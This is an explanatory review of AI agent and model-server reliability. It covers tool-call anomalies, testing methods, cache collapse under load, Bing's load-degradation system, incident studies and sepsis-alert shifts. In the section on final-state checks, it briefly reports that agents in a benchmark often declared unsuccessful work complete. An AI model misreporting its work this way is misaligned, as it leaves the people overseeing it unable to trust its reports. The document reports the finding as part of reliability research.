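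One alternative is to save long replies to files. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) reports that saving replies over 8,000 characters this way and summarising shorter ones extended typical sessions from 15–20 turns to 30–40. The agent still has to realise that it needs something in the file.

### Shared state and half-finished work

Some tools depend on a setting that another tool can change. Suppose a payment tool pays from whichever company account is active, and a reporting tool switches to a subsidiary's account to export its figures. The payment comes from the right account if it runs before the report, but from the wrong one if it runs after.

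The July 2026 revision of the Model Context Protocol makes some of these dependencies easier to see. It removed sessions, so a server that needs to keep information between calls now gives the agent an identifier to pass back as an ordinary argument. But the accounting software behind the server may still have an active account that doesn't appear in any tool call.

A workflow can also stop halfway. *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* (Trofimov and Novikov, 2026) describes an agent with €1,500 to spend on a trip. To save time, it books a €900 flight and a €700 hotel in parallel. Both calls succeed, but the total is €1,600. The agent cancels the trip and gets the hotel money back, but the flight is non-refundable. The paper lists eight such anomalies.

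| Anomaly | Example |
|---|---|
| Duplicated effect | The confirmation of a payment gets lost, and the agent pays again |
| Missing effect | The agent assumes that an unconfirmed payment went through, but it didn't |
| Orphaned compensation | The agent issues a refund without knowing whether the payment happened |
| Uncompensated residue | A cancelled trip leaves a non-refundable ticket |
| Premature effect | A job offer goes out before the approval, which the employer then denies |
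| Contaminated speculation | Invitations name a room whose reservation the agent later cancels |
| Conflicting effects | Two agents publish incompatible edits to the same file |
| Phantom compensation | A supplier acts on an offer that the agent then withdraws |

Idempotency keys prevent duplicates, but they don't show whether an interrupted action happened. Xu (2026), in *Idempotency Is Not Recovery*, tested this by interrupting an agent's software at chosen points while it changed records in a test system. In 200 trials with crashes or repeated requests, the simplest setup repeated an action 117 times, and the setup with all safeguards never did. Xu also switched off only the step that checks the test system's records after a crash. There were still no duplicates, but in all 100 trials where the crash came just after the action, the software could not determine whether the action had happened.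 Using all the safeguards reduced throughput to about a seventh of the simplest setup's.

Agents often lack the information needed for such a check. Trofimov and Novikov examined the standard safety labels on 98,291 public MCP tools. A label can mark a tool as safe to call twice, but there is no standard label for how to look up an action's outcome or undo it. Developers can add these functions to their own tools, but an agent has to learn each tool's method separately.

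### What happens as the list of tools grows

The model usually receives a description of every available tool, so a new tool changes the input even for tasks that don't use it. Xu, Dong and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in *ToolBottleneckBench* by adding tools to the list while keeping the tasks and the necessary tools the same. Across 21 combinations of model and settings, increasing the number of tools from 8 to 128 lowered the success rate by 17.5 percentage points. The drop was 12.3 points when the researchers cut the list to the necessary tools after the agent first called one of those tools.

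Most of the 12.3-point drop came from a 1,024-token limit on each response. With a long list, some models reached the limit before calling any tool. For the six most affected setups, raising the limit sixteenfold cut the loss from 43.7 points to 2.7. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash rarely reached the limit but still lost 18.1 points, so the limit was not the only cause.

Long chains of calls failed for a different reason. The success rate was 91.2% for chains of two calls and 85.0% for chains of 14, but zero for chains of 30, mainly because the agents used up their total allowance of 128,000 tokens. An operator who had tested only the shorter chains would have had little warning.

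The instructions in these tests told the model how to recognise the right tools, so the results are weak evidence about tools that are easy to confuse. *JTPRO* (2026) compared lists of 500 and 1,000 tools. Models chose the wrong tool more often with the longer list, but they still filled in the arguments well when they chose the right one.

Giving a model a shorter list of tools can help. In *Self-Evolving Agents via Likelihood-Guided Tool-Space Optimization* (2026), a small model's accuracy fell from 67.7% with 15 tools to 50.8% with 120, then rose to 59.8% with a trimmed list of 43. But trimming can remove a tool that the task needs. When Xu and colleagues used a keyword search to pick 16 tools from 2,048, the shortlist contained every tool the task needed only 19.4% of the time. Choosing the service first and then its tools raised this to 77.8%. Even a perfect shortlist would not have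 prevented the wholesaler's overpayment, because the task needed both the search tool and the booking tool.

### Typed interfaces

A typed interface declares what kind of value each tool accepts and returns. If one hotel tool declares "US dollars" and the other "euros", software can block the call before any money moves, but it can't detect the mistake if both declare only "number".

Ma and colleagues built a checker of this kind for ComfyUI. It caught 66.4% of the faults they introduced, all of which ComfyUI's own check had accepted, and 67% of 108 failures they rebuilt from user reports. It raised no false alarms on 765 working workflows.

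The checker can't catch an unintended connection if the types are compatible. If the search tool returned the price per night in euros and the booking tool needed the price of the whole stay in euros, a currency type would not catch the mistake. Types also can't protect a connection to a tool that doesn't declare them, and MCP doesn't require tools to describe their output.

Software also has to enforce the types. Xu and colleagues found no detectable improvement when they only added type information to the replies that models read.

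### Checks on the final state

The success of individual tool calls doesn't determine whether the whole run succeeds. In *FrontierChallenge* (2026), which tests agents on scientific workflows, 94.2% of successful runs with Claude Code included at least one tool error, compared with 80.7% of unsuccessful runs. The agents' reports were also unreliable. More than 78% of unsuccessful runs that scored above 50 ended with a message that the work was complete.

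A check on the final state examines what changed, such as which rooms the agent booked and how much it paid. It should also cover records the agent had no reason to touch, as the check in *CRM-Agent-Bench* (2026) does. But it needs an independent source for the right answer. Comparing the hotel payment with the hotel's invoice for €900 would reveal an error that comparing it with the agent's figure of 1,080 would miss.

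Some anomalies leave no trace in the final state. If an agent sends a job offer before it is approved and the approval then arrives, the records look correct, although the agent took a risk it shouldn't have. A final check also comes too late to prevent the loss on the non-refundable flight. The software would have to add up the two prices before booking either.

### Covering all pairs and triples

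Testers often count how many tools their tests use. *AgentAssay* (2026) defines tool coverage as the share of tools that the tests call at least once, and notes that one trivial call counts as much as many varied ones. Coverage can therefore reach 100% even if no test combines two tools.

Combinatorial testing instead covers all small combinations in as few tests as possible. *Combinatorial Methods for Event Sequence Testing* (Kuhn, Higdon and colleagues, 2012) introduced a version for ordered events. Each test runs every event once, in a different order. Two tests cover all ordered pairs, because the second can reverse the first. Covering all ordered triples takes more tests, but far fewer than one per triple, as a table in NIST's *Testing Event Sequences* shows.

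| Tools | Ordered triples | Tests that cover all triples |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 720 | 14 |
| 20 | 6,840 | 22 |
| 40 | 59,280 | 32 |

Few tests are needed because each one covers many ordered triples. Any three tools can occur in six orders, so a test that runs the tools in random order has a one in six chance of containing a particular ordered triple. Some test must therefore cover at least a sixth of the triples not yet covered. If testers always pick the test that covers the most new triples, at most 59,280 × (5/6)ᵏ remain uncovered after k tests, which is less than one after 61 tests. In practice, Kuhn and colleagues needed only 32.

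In a system of devices connected to a laptop, the method found errors that no pair of events could explain. LogiGear Magazine's *Combinatorial Software Testing* describes a web server in which almost 90% of failures depended on three or fewer values. About 40% depended on a single value and another 30% on two. These figures come from conventional software, and agents may not follow the same pattern.

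The method has gaps even for triples. The three tools don't have to run consecutively or exchange data, so a test could run the hotel search and then the booking tool without passing the price between them. Some orders are impossible, such as cancelling a booking before making it. Kuhn and colleagues had to rework six of their 12 planned tests because of constraints like this. Because agents vary from run to run, one test per order may not be enough. If a combination fails 10% of the time, testers would need 22 runs for a 90% chance of seeing it fail at least once.

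A test can run a faulty combination of tools without revealing the fault. If each pair of tools were tested in both orders, one test would run the hotel search before the booking tool. Even if the agent passed the price from the search to the booking tool, every call would report success, and the test would pass unless someone had specified what the room should cost.

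## Load experiments on model servers

A burst of new sessions can leave a model server slow for more than an hour after the burst ends, even if the model, the agents and their tools work as designed. In November 2026, several teams published experiments on how this happens and how to stop it. Most studied the memory where the server keeps its work on earlier parts of a conversation.

### What the server keeps in memory

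A language model handles a request in two stages. In prefill it processes the whole prompt, and in decode it generates the reply one token at a time. For every token, the model calculates two sets of numbers, called keys and values, which it reuses for each later token. The server stores them in the KV cache, in the memory of its GPU, the chip that runs the model.

The KV cache for Qwen3-8B, the small open-weight model in Huang and Liu's main experiment, needs 144 KiB per token, so a 37,000-token conversation takes about 5.5 GB. Their server had room for 400,000 tokens.

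The server keeps these numbers in a prefix cache after a reply, for the agent's next call. That call is a hit if the server still holds the earlier part of the conversation, and a miss if it has discarded it. For a conversation of 21,600 tokens, Huang and Liu measured about 0.15 seconds of prefill after a hit and 2 seconds after a miss.

Agents depend on cache hits more than chatbots do, because they send long conversations and get short replies. *CacheWise* (2026) examined real sessions with the coding agent Claude Code and found that, without cache reuse, the ratio of prompt tokens to generated tokens would be about 21 times that of chatbots.

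Servers can't keep the cached data for every session, so they discard some of it, usually whatever has gone unused the longest. An agent waiting for a slow tool is therefore likely to lose its cached data first. In *Understanding KV Residency in Production-Scale Agentic LLM Workloads*, Arya, Bari and colleagues (2026) studied Microsoft's Deep Research agent, where about 80% of the tokens in prompts came from the cache. Using the dimensions of a public model because the real ones are confidential, they estimated that holding every open session at the busiest moment would take 501.8 TB of GPU memory, and that models would be working on the stored sessions only 5.6% of the time.

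### A five-minute burst

Huang and Liu ran their main experiment on single GPUs with vLLM, a widely used open-source serving program. Each simulated session made 25 calls to the model, and its conversation grew from about 6,000 to 37,000 tokens. New sessions arrived at random, on average one every 29 seconds, which was about 70% of the rate the server could sustain with a working cache.

The experiment used pairs of 90-minute server runs. Both runs in a pair received the same sessions, except that one also received about 16 extra sessions between minutes 15 and 20.

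In 9 of the 12 pairs, only the run with the burst stayed degraded to the end. Both runs stayed degraded in two pairs, and neither did in one. If the burst made no difference, the chance that all nine differing pairs would differ in the same direction would be 2 × (1/2)⁹, or about 0.4%.

| | Healthy runs | Degraded runs |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt tokens taken from the cache | About 95% | 10–13% |
| Model calls completed per second | About 0.9 | About 0.4 |
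| Sessions open near the end | 5–9 | 109–175 |

The few remaining cache hits came from a block of instructions that opened every session. In 7 of the 11 degraded burst runs, the hit ratio (the share of prompt tokens taken from the cache) was still only 10% to 12% after all the extra sessions had finished, so unfinished work from the burst doesn't explain the slowdown.

Huang and Liu also switched prefix caching off and added the same 16 sessions. They lowered the arrival rate to about a quarter of the original, because a server without a cache can handle far less load. The backlog grew and then shrank, although two of the four runs were still catching up at the end. In a separate test, they kept the cache on but limited active sessions to the number it could hold, and none of the ten runs stayed degraded. Both results suggest that the cache caused the lasting slowdown.

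SGLang, another serving program, recovered every time from a two-minute doubling of arrivals that made vLLM collapse in 4 of 10 runs. After five minutes at 2.5 times the usual arrival rate, however, all four SGLang runs stayed degraded, while the four matching runs without a burst stayed healthy.

The results for a larger model, Qwen3-32B, are less clear. Here the researchers copied the lengths and timing of real coding-agent sessions. At 0.025 sessions a second, one of four runs with a burst ended up degraded and another partly degraded, but a longer run without a burst also collapsed after about 55 minutes. At 0.03, all four runs without a burst collapsed. The collapse also occurs with more realistic sessions, but these runs provide little evidence about whether a burst causes it.

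### Collapse without a burst

In the main experiment, two of the 12 runs without a burst also collapsed, after 25 and 30 minutes. Random arrivals sometimes cluster, and at 70% of capacity a cluster was occasionally enough to cause a collapse. Bursts of 11 and 13 extra sessions caused a collapse, but one of 17 didn't, so the outcome must depend on the state of the sessions already open as well as the size of the burst.

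Other sudden changes can have the same effect. Huang and Liu emptied the cache in the middle of a run, as a restart or a model update would, and one of five runs never recovered. In another test, they replaced short sessions with long ones at the same arrival rate, and both runs without any control collapsed.

A slow tool can also bring down the model server. Valse and Jannesari made every tool call take 30 seconds longer, without adding sessions. All three runs collapsed when the delay lasted half an hour, but only one of three did when it lasted 15 minutes. *KAIROS* (2026) reports that lowering a GPU's clock frequency to save power can backfire, because conversations then stay in memory longer and crowd one another out.

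### Why the server doesn't catch up

In Huang and Liu's measurements, slow service and a crowded cache came to reinforce each other. In one run, the open sessions needed about 60% of the cache before the burst and 140% ten minutes after it began. From then on, the server tended to discard each conversation from the cache before its agent called again. The prompt tokens it had to process rose from about 1,100 to 6,400 a second, which slowed it further. By the end, the open sessions needed 4.8 times the available space. In the paired run without a burst, they never needed more than 83%.

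The limit of about 0.013 new sessions a second, above which a collapsed server can't clear its backlog, follows from the cost of a miss. Over 25 calls, a session sends prompts totalling about 540,000 tokens. If every call misses, the server needs about 0.146 milliseconds per token, or roughly 78 seconds for the whole session. It can then complete at most

1/78 ≈ 0.013 sessions a second

The test's arrival rate, 0.035 per second, lies between this limit and the 0.05 that the server could handle with a warm cache. When calls hit the cache, each second of arrivals adds 0.7 seconds of work. Once every call misses, it adds 0.035 × 78, or 2.7 seconds, so the backlog must grow.

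To check this, the researchers made the server collapse and then lowered the arrival rate. The remaining work shrank when sessions arrived at 0.006 a second, stayed roughly level at 0.010 and grew at 0.014. At 0.006, it fell by about 900 seconds' worth per hour, roughly half what the simple calculation predicts, although that figure comes from a single run. The cache did not start working again in any of these runs while the researchers watched, which they did for two hours in most cases.

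With more cache, it takes a bigger burst to cause a collapse, but the 0.013 limit stays the same because each miss still takes as much work. When Huang and Liu let the server store discarded data in 128 GiB of ordinary computer memory, four of six burst runs still collapsed, but between minutes 40 and 60 instead of 20 and 25.

An operator could easily miss a collapse, because the server's GPU stays busy. Huang and Liu recommend monitoring the hit ratio and comparing the number of open sessions with the number the cache can hold, which was about 18 in their main test.

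### Ways out of a collapse

Huang and Liu next compared several controls on servers that had already collapsed. Sessions arrived at a rate of 0.04 per second, a four-minute burst began at minute 10, and each control started at minute 20. They counted a run as recovered once its hit ratio reached 80% and stayed there.

| Control | Runs recovered | Minutes to recover | Sessions from the next 20 minutes that finished |
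|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 of 8 | – | 0% |
| Hold back new sessions only | 2 of 8 | 21–23 | 0–92% |
| Adjust a session limit by response time, with pausing | 5 of 7 | 14–25 | 50–100% |
| Fixed session limit, with pausing | 7 of 7 | 6 or less | 100% |
| Memory limit, with pausing | 7 of 7 | Under 5 | 100% |

Holding back new sessions did little to reduce the work left in sessions already open. In the directly comparable runs, 29 to 48 sessions were in the system when the controls started, with 421 to 831 calls still to make in total. At about 0.4 calls a second, those calls would take roughly 18 to 35 minutes.

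Pausing sessions works faster. The software in front of the server lets a session finish its current call, then holds the next one. The server can discard the paused conversation from its cache, which makes room for other sessions to get hits again. The paused session usually has one miss when it resumes.

The memory limit pauses sessions when the total tokens of all active sessions exceed 95% of the cache, and admits waiting sessions when the total would stay within 75%. The gap between the two thresholds keeps it from switching back and forth between pausing and admitting. Huang and Liu trace the idea to Peter Denning's 1968 work on computers that ran more programs than fitted in memory, and *CONCUR* (2026) had already controlled the number of active agents in offline batches.

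The fixed session limit did equally well in this test because all the sessions were alike and the researchers had tuned the limit to them. When long sessions replaced short ones, limits of 22 and 34 were too loose and the server collapsed. Limits of 10 and 14 prevented that but made users wait needlessly while sessions were still short, for up to 13 minutes in the worst tenth of cases. The memory limit avoided both problems. When it was on from the start, none of 12 other runs collapsed after a burst or an emptied cache.

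With pausing, sessions that arrived during the recovery took a median of 11.6 minutes to finish under the memory limit, compared with 3.8 minutes on a server that had never collapsed. Pausing also doesn't add capacity. In one test with the 32B model, cache hits returned but the queue kept growing, because sessions arrived slightly faster than even a warm server could complete them. Such a server needs more hardware or load shedding (refusing some sessions so that it can serve the rest).

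Valse and Jannesari reached similar conclusions about recovery after testing two serving programs, two kinds of GPU and two models. They used a much larger burst of 200 sessions within a minute. In all 30 runs with a burst, the server had no hits for the remaining two hours, while all 30 matching runs without one stayed healthy. In one setup, they found that the smallest burst that caused this was between 40 and 60 sessions.

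They then tried cutting arrivals on collapsed servers. At about 1.15 times the rate the server could handle without a cache, all three runs stayed collapsed. At 0.85 times that rate, the backlog shrank so slowly that their model predicted it would clear about seven and a half hours into the run. Stopping arrivals for ten minutes failed in both attempts. Stopping them for an hour worked in both, but the server turned away more than 350 sessions each time.

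The researchers limited the number of sessions on nine collapsed servers and made the excess sessions wait. This restored all nine servers. Hits returned within three minutes, and the servers stayed healthy after the researchers removed the limit. No session was lost, though paused sessions waited six to ten minutes on average.

### A surge on a server with separate stages

Large services often run prefill and decode on separate GPUs. *When Cache Pressure Becomes a Trap* (Lu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested this arrangement with recorded agent sessions. Arrivals doubled for ten minutes and then returned to normal. Over the next hour, the number of sessions that arrived and received good service fell about 88%, from 138 to 17. Good service meant that the session finished within four times its normal duration and the reply appeared at an acceptable pace. The server still completed 80% as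 many model calls as in a run without the surge, so a monitor that counted calls would have shown only a modest problem. A smaller surge of 33% caused no lasting harm.

Lu and colleagues also tested the cause directly. They sent a burst of short sessions and, in one run, ended them all when the burst was over. Service recovered within two minutes. In a matching run, they let the sessions finish on their own, which took up to 25 minutes. By then too many ordinary sessions had piled up, and their number kept growing after the last burst session ended. This is stronger evidence for the loop than a falling hit ratio alone, because the effect went away when the researchers removed the suspected cause.

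The simulations all started from the same collapsed state and varied only the later arrivals. After a fourfold surge, a server that relied on GPU memory alone recovered when arrivals fell to 10% of the rate that normally overloads it, but not at 20%. That fits Huang and Liu's finding that arrivals must drop far below the usual capacity for a server to recover.

The teams differ on the remedy. Lu and colleagues' system, BASIN, lets sessions finish once they have started. It controls which sessions enter and in what order, and borrows idle memory from the decode GPUs. In tests on four GPUs, a simpler version of BASIN delivered 1.2 to 1.7 times as many well-served sessions as the best rival. When the researchers switched on the full version in a simulated server that had already collapsed, the backlog took 103 to 128 minutes to clear. Huang and Liu's queues cleared in 10 to 30 minutes, but with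 different servers and backlogs, so the figures don't show that pausing is better.

The cache hit ratio also differed between the studies, falling to 27% in Lu and colleagues' test, about 10% in Huang and Liu's, and zero in Valse and Jannesari's, where sessions shared no opening instructions.

Valse and Jannesari found that a collapsed server can finish sessions at a higher rate than it could sustain, but this holds only for some mixes of sessions. When they gave nearly every session exactly 20 calls, their theory predicted the opposite, and all six test runs matched this prediction. Almost no sessions finished for a long stretch after the burst, then many finished close together, and after that the completion rate fell below what the server could sustain.

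### When clients give up and try again

All of these collapses could happen without retries. In *Cancellation Is Not Enough*, Zhang and Wang (2026) studied servers where retries were the main problem. Each request was a single prompt of about 12,000 tokens. Requests were sent at 60% of the server's capacity, except during a 107-second burst at 2.7 times capacity. Clients timed out after 120 seconds and retried up to three times.

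Service recovered in eight or nine minutes without retries, but with them the server answered none of the requests that arrived in the 12 minutes after the burst. Dropping each request when its client gave up raised the share of later requests answered to between 12% and 38%, though service still didn't recover in any run.

The queue held about 120 seconds' worth of requests, so a retry typically reached the front less than half a second before its own deadline. The server started processing the prompt, the client timed out, and the next retry went to the back of the queue. In the runs the researchers traced in detail, 79% to 85% of the prompt tokens the server processed belonged to requests it later dropped. vLLM's own count of prompt tokens missed a third to half of this work because it counts a prompt only when the reply begins.

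Recovery also depended on the size of the backlog. A burst at 1.5 times capacity left about 54 seconds of work, well within the timeout, and all three tested models recovered despite retries.

Zhang and Wang then compared remedies. Limiting retries to 10% of first attempts restored service, but only about half of the requests from the burst got an answer. Connecting each retry to the work already in progress for the same request let the server answer every request, though many answers were late. This failed if the server dropped the work as soon as the client disconnected, because the retry then had nothing to connect to. Having the server wait ten seconds before dropping the work solved the problem.

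They also limited vLLM's own queue to 100 requests. Service recovered quickly, but the server answered only 41% of the requests from the burst, compared with 52% without any control. Clients gave up after four refusals.

Refusing requests does less harm if they can wait somewhere else. *Cap-and-Track* (Novotny, Szeto and colleagues, 2026) describes such a system, which Meta uses to analyse posts and live video. Each server refuses requests above a limit, and the refused requests wait in a durable queue outside the server. In a test at about twice capacity, a server without a limit stayed busy but soon completed no requests in time, while one with a limit kept working normally. Before Meta set these limits on one live service, the time within which 99% of requests finished had risen from 5 seconds to 511. Once the servers began refusing requests, there were no timeouts for six days. No user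 waits for these results, so the design suits the wholesaler's overnight invoices better than a customer's chat.

### From test servers to large services

The cache experiments used one to four GPUs per server and open-weight models with 7 to 35 billion parameters. The sessions were synthetic or followed recordings, and no real agent reacted to the delays. Clients never retried in Huang and Liu's experiments or in Valse and Jannesari's, and the requests in Zhang and Wang's had no later turns. How the two kinds of collapse combine is therefore unknown, although an agent service could easily have both long conversations and clients that retry.

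Large providers differ from these test servers in ways that could help or hurt. Real conversations are often longer. In one set of everyday coding sessions that Huang and Liu examined, the median call contained 136,000 tokens. Fewer long conversations fit in a given cache, and each miss takes more computation. But a provider with thousands of GPUs can spread calls that happen to arrive together over many servers. Spreading calls reduces cache reuse, though, if an agent's next call goes to a server that doesn't hold its conversation. In Arya and colleagues' data from Microsoft, reuse averaged 89% when consecutive calls stayed on the same deployment and 29% when they moved to another in the region.

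Lu and colleagues compared their surges with two records of real traffic from Alibaba. Traffic in the busiest ten minutes exceeded the hourly average by 16% to 49%. In their simulations, surges of 25% to 50% caused a collapse only when the server was already close to overload. Ordinary peaks therefore seem dangerous mainly for services with little spare capacity, but the comparison doesn't show how often any provider's servers collapse. None of these studies documents such a collapse at a large provider.

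A software fault can also cause a low hit ratio in a live service. In July 2026, a new version of LiteLLM, software that passes requests on to model providers, broke prompt caching for some users of Claude Code. Wang, Dholakia and Jaffer (2026) say in *Incident Report* that hit rates fell from about 90% to between 25% and 45%, and that teams' daily spending doubled or tripled. Pausing sessions would not have helped, because the load was not the cause. To tell a software fault from excess load, an operator would have to check whether the open sessions still fit in the cache.

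## Operating records from deployed systems

Bing, Microsoft's search engine, has more than a billion monthly users and relies on many services that share the same models. *HiLO* (Risvik, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a load spike of less than ten minutes that disrupted one of Bing's datacentres for more than four hours. Unlike the load experiments, this spike affected real users.

### A short spike at Bing

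Microsoft released a feature that sent extra calls to a shared service for running models. The service had enough capacity in tests on a small part of Bing's traffic, but after the full release, one datacentre was already close to its limit when a spike arrived. The model service stayed up by switching to a reduced mode. But dependent services kept calling it because Bing had no coordinated way to reduce their demand, and delays and errors spread through them.

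Microsoft measures consistency by taking pairs of identical queries from the same period and calculating the share of pairs that get identical results. That share fell from about 90% to 63%, and OneDCG, Bing's main relevance score, fell by 1.11 points. A check on whether the model service was running would not have detected either change.

The problem lasted hours longer than the spike, so it resembles a metastable failure, and Risvik and colleagues use it to illustrate that risk. However, the new feature was still making its extra calls after the spike ended. Over the next two days, relevance dipped whenever load rose, and it returned to normal only after engineers reduced those calls. The damage may therefore have lasted because of a feedback loop, a continuing shortage of capacity, or both. Bing's engineers were repairing a live service, so they did not remove one cause at a time to find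 out.

### Reduced versions of the whole product

Each service in Microsoft's Bing used to follow its own rules under load. A dozen services with four levels of reduction each can form 4¹², or almost 17 million, combinations, which is far too many to test. Since 2025, Bing has run HiLO (High Load Optimizer), which allows only six versions of the search product, from L0, the full version, to L5, the most reduced.

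Each service reports a load factor, which rises as the service approaches its limit. Services calculate this from whatever tends to run short, such as processor time or queue space. Every two minutes, HiLO combines the load factors and selects one of the six versions, which sets the level of every participating service. Services can therefore send less work to a model that is short of capacity. If HiLO fails, the services go back to their own rules.

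For one ranking model, L1 cuts calls by about 3% and L5 by about 29%, mainly by considering fewer documents and fewer variants of each query. Relevance drops by less than 0.25 points, whereas skipping the model altogether lowers it by well over 0.5. Microsoft tests each version on copied or artificial traffic, then on 0.5% of users for one to three days, and then on 1% and 5%. Designing the versions often takes weeks or months. Analyzing one service with more than 90,000 small workflows took three months.

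Risvik and colleagues report that HiLO handles two traffic surges a week on average. In January 2026, it handled nine, which lasted from about ten minutes to three hours and peaked at 1.02 to 2.38 times a datacentre's normal peak. Relevance fell most during the largest surge, by 0.425 points, which is within Microsoft's limit of 0.5. Bing's availability stayed above 99.95%.

Microsoft operates and evaluates HiLO, and chose which incidents to publish. The January figures are good evidence that Bing can stay within its limits during such surges, but weaker evidence of how much HiLO contributed, because no similar datacentre went through the same surges without it. Comparing those results with the earlier loss of 1.11 points sets a whole month against one incident that Microsoft selected because it went badly.

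The planned capacity tests are a closer comparison, but they show little difference in relevance. At about twice the normal peak load, relevance fell by 0.05 and 0.02 points in two datacentres without HiLO and did not fall with it. HiLO did reduce the share of searches that returned no results. These tests raised the load slowly, so they don't show the effect of a sudden jump.

The relevance score also does not capture some of the effect on users. In Microsoft's experiments, L1, the mildest reduction, lowered a measure of fresh content by about 11%, and mobile users rephrased their searches 3.5% more often.

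Degrading a service successfully can hide a problem. For more than two weeks, several datacentres ran reduced versions of the service every day because one model lacked capacity. Relevance and error rates stayed within their limits, so the shortage looked less serious than it was. Microsoft now tracks how often, how deeply and for how long HiLO reduces the service.

### Counts of incidents in AI services

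Researchers have also counted incidents across many services. *An Empirical Characterization of Outages and Incidents in Public Services* (Chu, Talluri and colleagues, 2025) uses reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Character.AI published about eight services up to August 2024. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) uses Microsoft's internal records from June 2020 to February 2024. It found hundreds of thousands of incidents related to generative AI but studied causes only in a subset of severe ones, and Microsoft withheld the size of that subset. *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (Ranganathan, Zhang and Wu, 2025) examines all 156 severe incidents that occurred between April and June 2025 on a Microsoft platform for running AI models.

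| | Chu and colleagues | Chen and colleagues | Ranganathan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source | Public status pages | Microsoft's internal records | Microsoft's internal records |
| Main causes | Rarely published | Infrastructure 27.2%, configuration 24.5%, code 21.5% | Serving software 60%, infrastructure 20%, model configuration 16% |
| Found by automatic monitors | Not reported | 61.7% | 74% |
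| Time to repair | Median of about one hour | 1.7 times as long as for other cloud services | A quarter took more than about 32 hours in April and 49 in May |

The repair times differ partly because the studies measure different things. Microsoft's 2025 figures cover severe incidents, measured from when they began until engineers contained them. Times taken from a public status page usually start at the operator's first notice, which can come later than the failure itself. During a ChatGPT outage in April 2024, user complaints rose about 26 minutes before OpenAI reported that it was investigating.

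Chen and colleagues found that people, rather than monitors, discovered 38.3% of incidents in Microsoft's generative-AI services, compared with 13.7% in its other cloud services. Monitors for the AI services also had a higher false-alarm rate, 11.0% compared with 3.8%. Almost 46% of the AI services were still in development or preview, so these gaps may have narrowed since.

None of the three studies reports what share of incidents came from changes or overload, but the repairs give some indication. In Chen and colleagues' sample, engineers ended 15.2% of incidents by rolling back to an earlier version, which normally works only if a change caused the incident. They ended another 11.7% by adding capacity or raising a configured limit. The true shares are probably higher, since engineers can also fix a bad change without rolling it back, and almost 20% of incidents ended without repair.

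In Ranganathan and colleagues' data, the serving software ran out of resources in about 17% of all incidents. Another 24% involved timeouts, which can come from overload or from requests that take a long time. Engineers increased capacity in just under 10% of incidents. Only two of the 156 incidents count as rollout problems, but about 28 others involved faulty deployment templates or faulty headers (the information sent along with a request), and a change probably introduced some of these faults. When an incident had several causes, the researchers classified it by the one mentioned first in its summary, so the categories may hide combinations of causes.

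The public data also can't show whether incidents come from heavy use or from changes to the systems. Chu and colleagues found that incidents peaked between 8:00 and 16:00 Pacific time, and on weekdays for OpenAI and Anthropic. Use is heavy at these times, but engineers are also most likely to release changes then.

Chu and colleagues also found that 72% of Anthropic's incidents affected all three of its services in the study, whereas only 8% of OpenAI's affected all four of its own. Outages at different providers were not correlated, so they suggest using one provider as a backup for another. Notebookcheck (2026) warns that two subscriptions help only if the services don't depend on the same things.

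### What an outage does to the people who rely on AI

In *AIDA*, Wu (2026) compiled a much larger and newer registry of 5,868 incidents at 30 providers between January 2025 and October 2026. Wu then compared the outages with activity on Ethereum, a public blockchain that records the release of new trading programs and their trades.

On the day of an eight-hour outage, the number of traders releasing new programs fell to about 67% of the usual level. It was still low two days later and rebounded on the third day. Programs already running kept trading normally, probably because they don't have time to consult a language model. Ethereum produces a block every 12 seconds, and bots compete within milliseconds. The blockchain doesn't record which traders use AI tools, so Wu infers their dependence from the timing. The same people's releases of non-trading programs didn't fall, which strengthens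 the inference.

If a wholesaler's programmers use an AI assistant to write its payment software, an outage of the assistant delays the next version. But if the software itself calls a model for every invoice, an outage of the model stops the payments.

### Spring 2020 in hospitals

The start of the COVID-19 pandemic is an older example, but it affected many organisations at once and reached each hospital on a known date. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) examines the Epic Sepsis Model, which warns staff that a patient may have sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. The study aligned the records by the date of each hospital's first COVID-19 case. The table gives daily figures for all 24 hospitals combined.

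| Week starting | Patients in hospital | Alerts per day | Patients with an alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 days before the first case | 10,159 | 953 | 9% |
| Day of the first case | 9,830 | 921 | 9% |
| 14 days after | 6,861 | 1,042 | 15% |
| 21 days after | 6,634 | 1,363 | 21% |
| 35 days after | 6,536 | 1,504 | 23% |

Between the first row and the fourth, alerts rose by 43% even though the number of patients fell by 35%. The change took weeks rather than hours, but that still left very little time to gather outcomes and retrain a medical model.

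The percentage rose partly because hospitals cancelled planned operations, which left patients who were sicker on average. If none of the missing patients would have triggered an alert, the same 953 alerts among 6,634 patients would have raised the share from 9% to about 14%. The rest of the increase came from 410 additional alerts a day.

The University of Michigan paused the model's alerts in April 2020, three to four weeks after its first COVID-19 hospitalisation, because nurses reported too many alerts. Wong and colleagues confirmed that alerts had risen but didn't measure accuracy, so the model may have been wrong more often, or it may have been correctly identifying very sick people. Even correct alerts can be a burden when a hospital has too few staff to respond.

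Later research makes it more likely that many of the alerts were correct. *Use of Electronic Clinical Data to Track Incidence and Mortality* (Shappell, Klompas and colleagues, 2023) covers 431,017 hospital stays in Massachusetts between March 2020 and November 2022. COVID-19 itself caused sepsis in 28.2% of the stays in which patients tested positive. In the first months, about a third of patients with this form of sepsis died.

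As with alarms about unfamiliar inputs, a larger share of alerts can be correct when real cases are more common. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* gives suitable figures from a recent test. The model detected 62% of sepsis cases and wrongly flagged 12.4% of other patients. With sepsis in 3.3% of hospital stays, it raised about six false alerts for every correct one. If sepsis were present in 28.2% of stays and the error rates stayed the same, the share of correct alerts would be

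(0.62 × 0.282) / (0.62 × 0.282 + 0.124 × 0.718) = 0.66

or about two thirds. Nobody knows whether the error rates did stay the same in 2020, when the model was processing data from patients with a new disease.

A correct alert could still lead to the wrong response. Wong and colleagues point out that hospitals designed many of their procedures for bacterial sepsis, and that these procedures may not suit patients with a virus. Sepsis became more common, which is called a label shift, and the best response to some alerts also changed.

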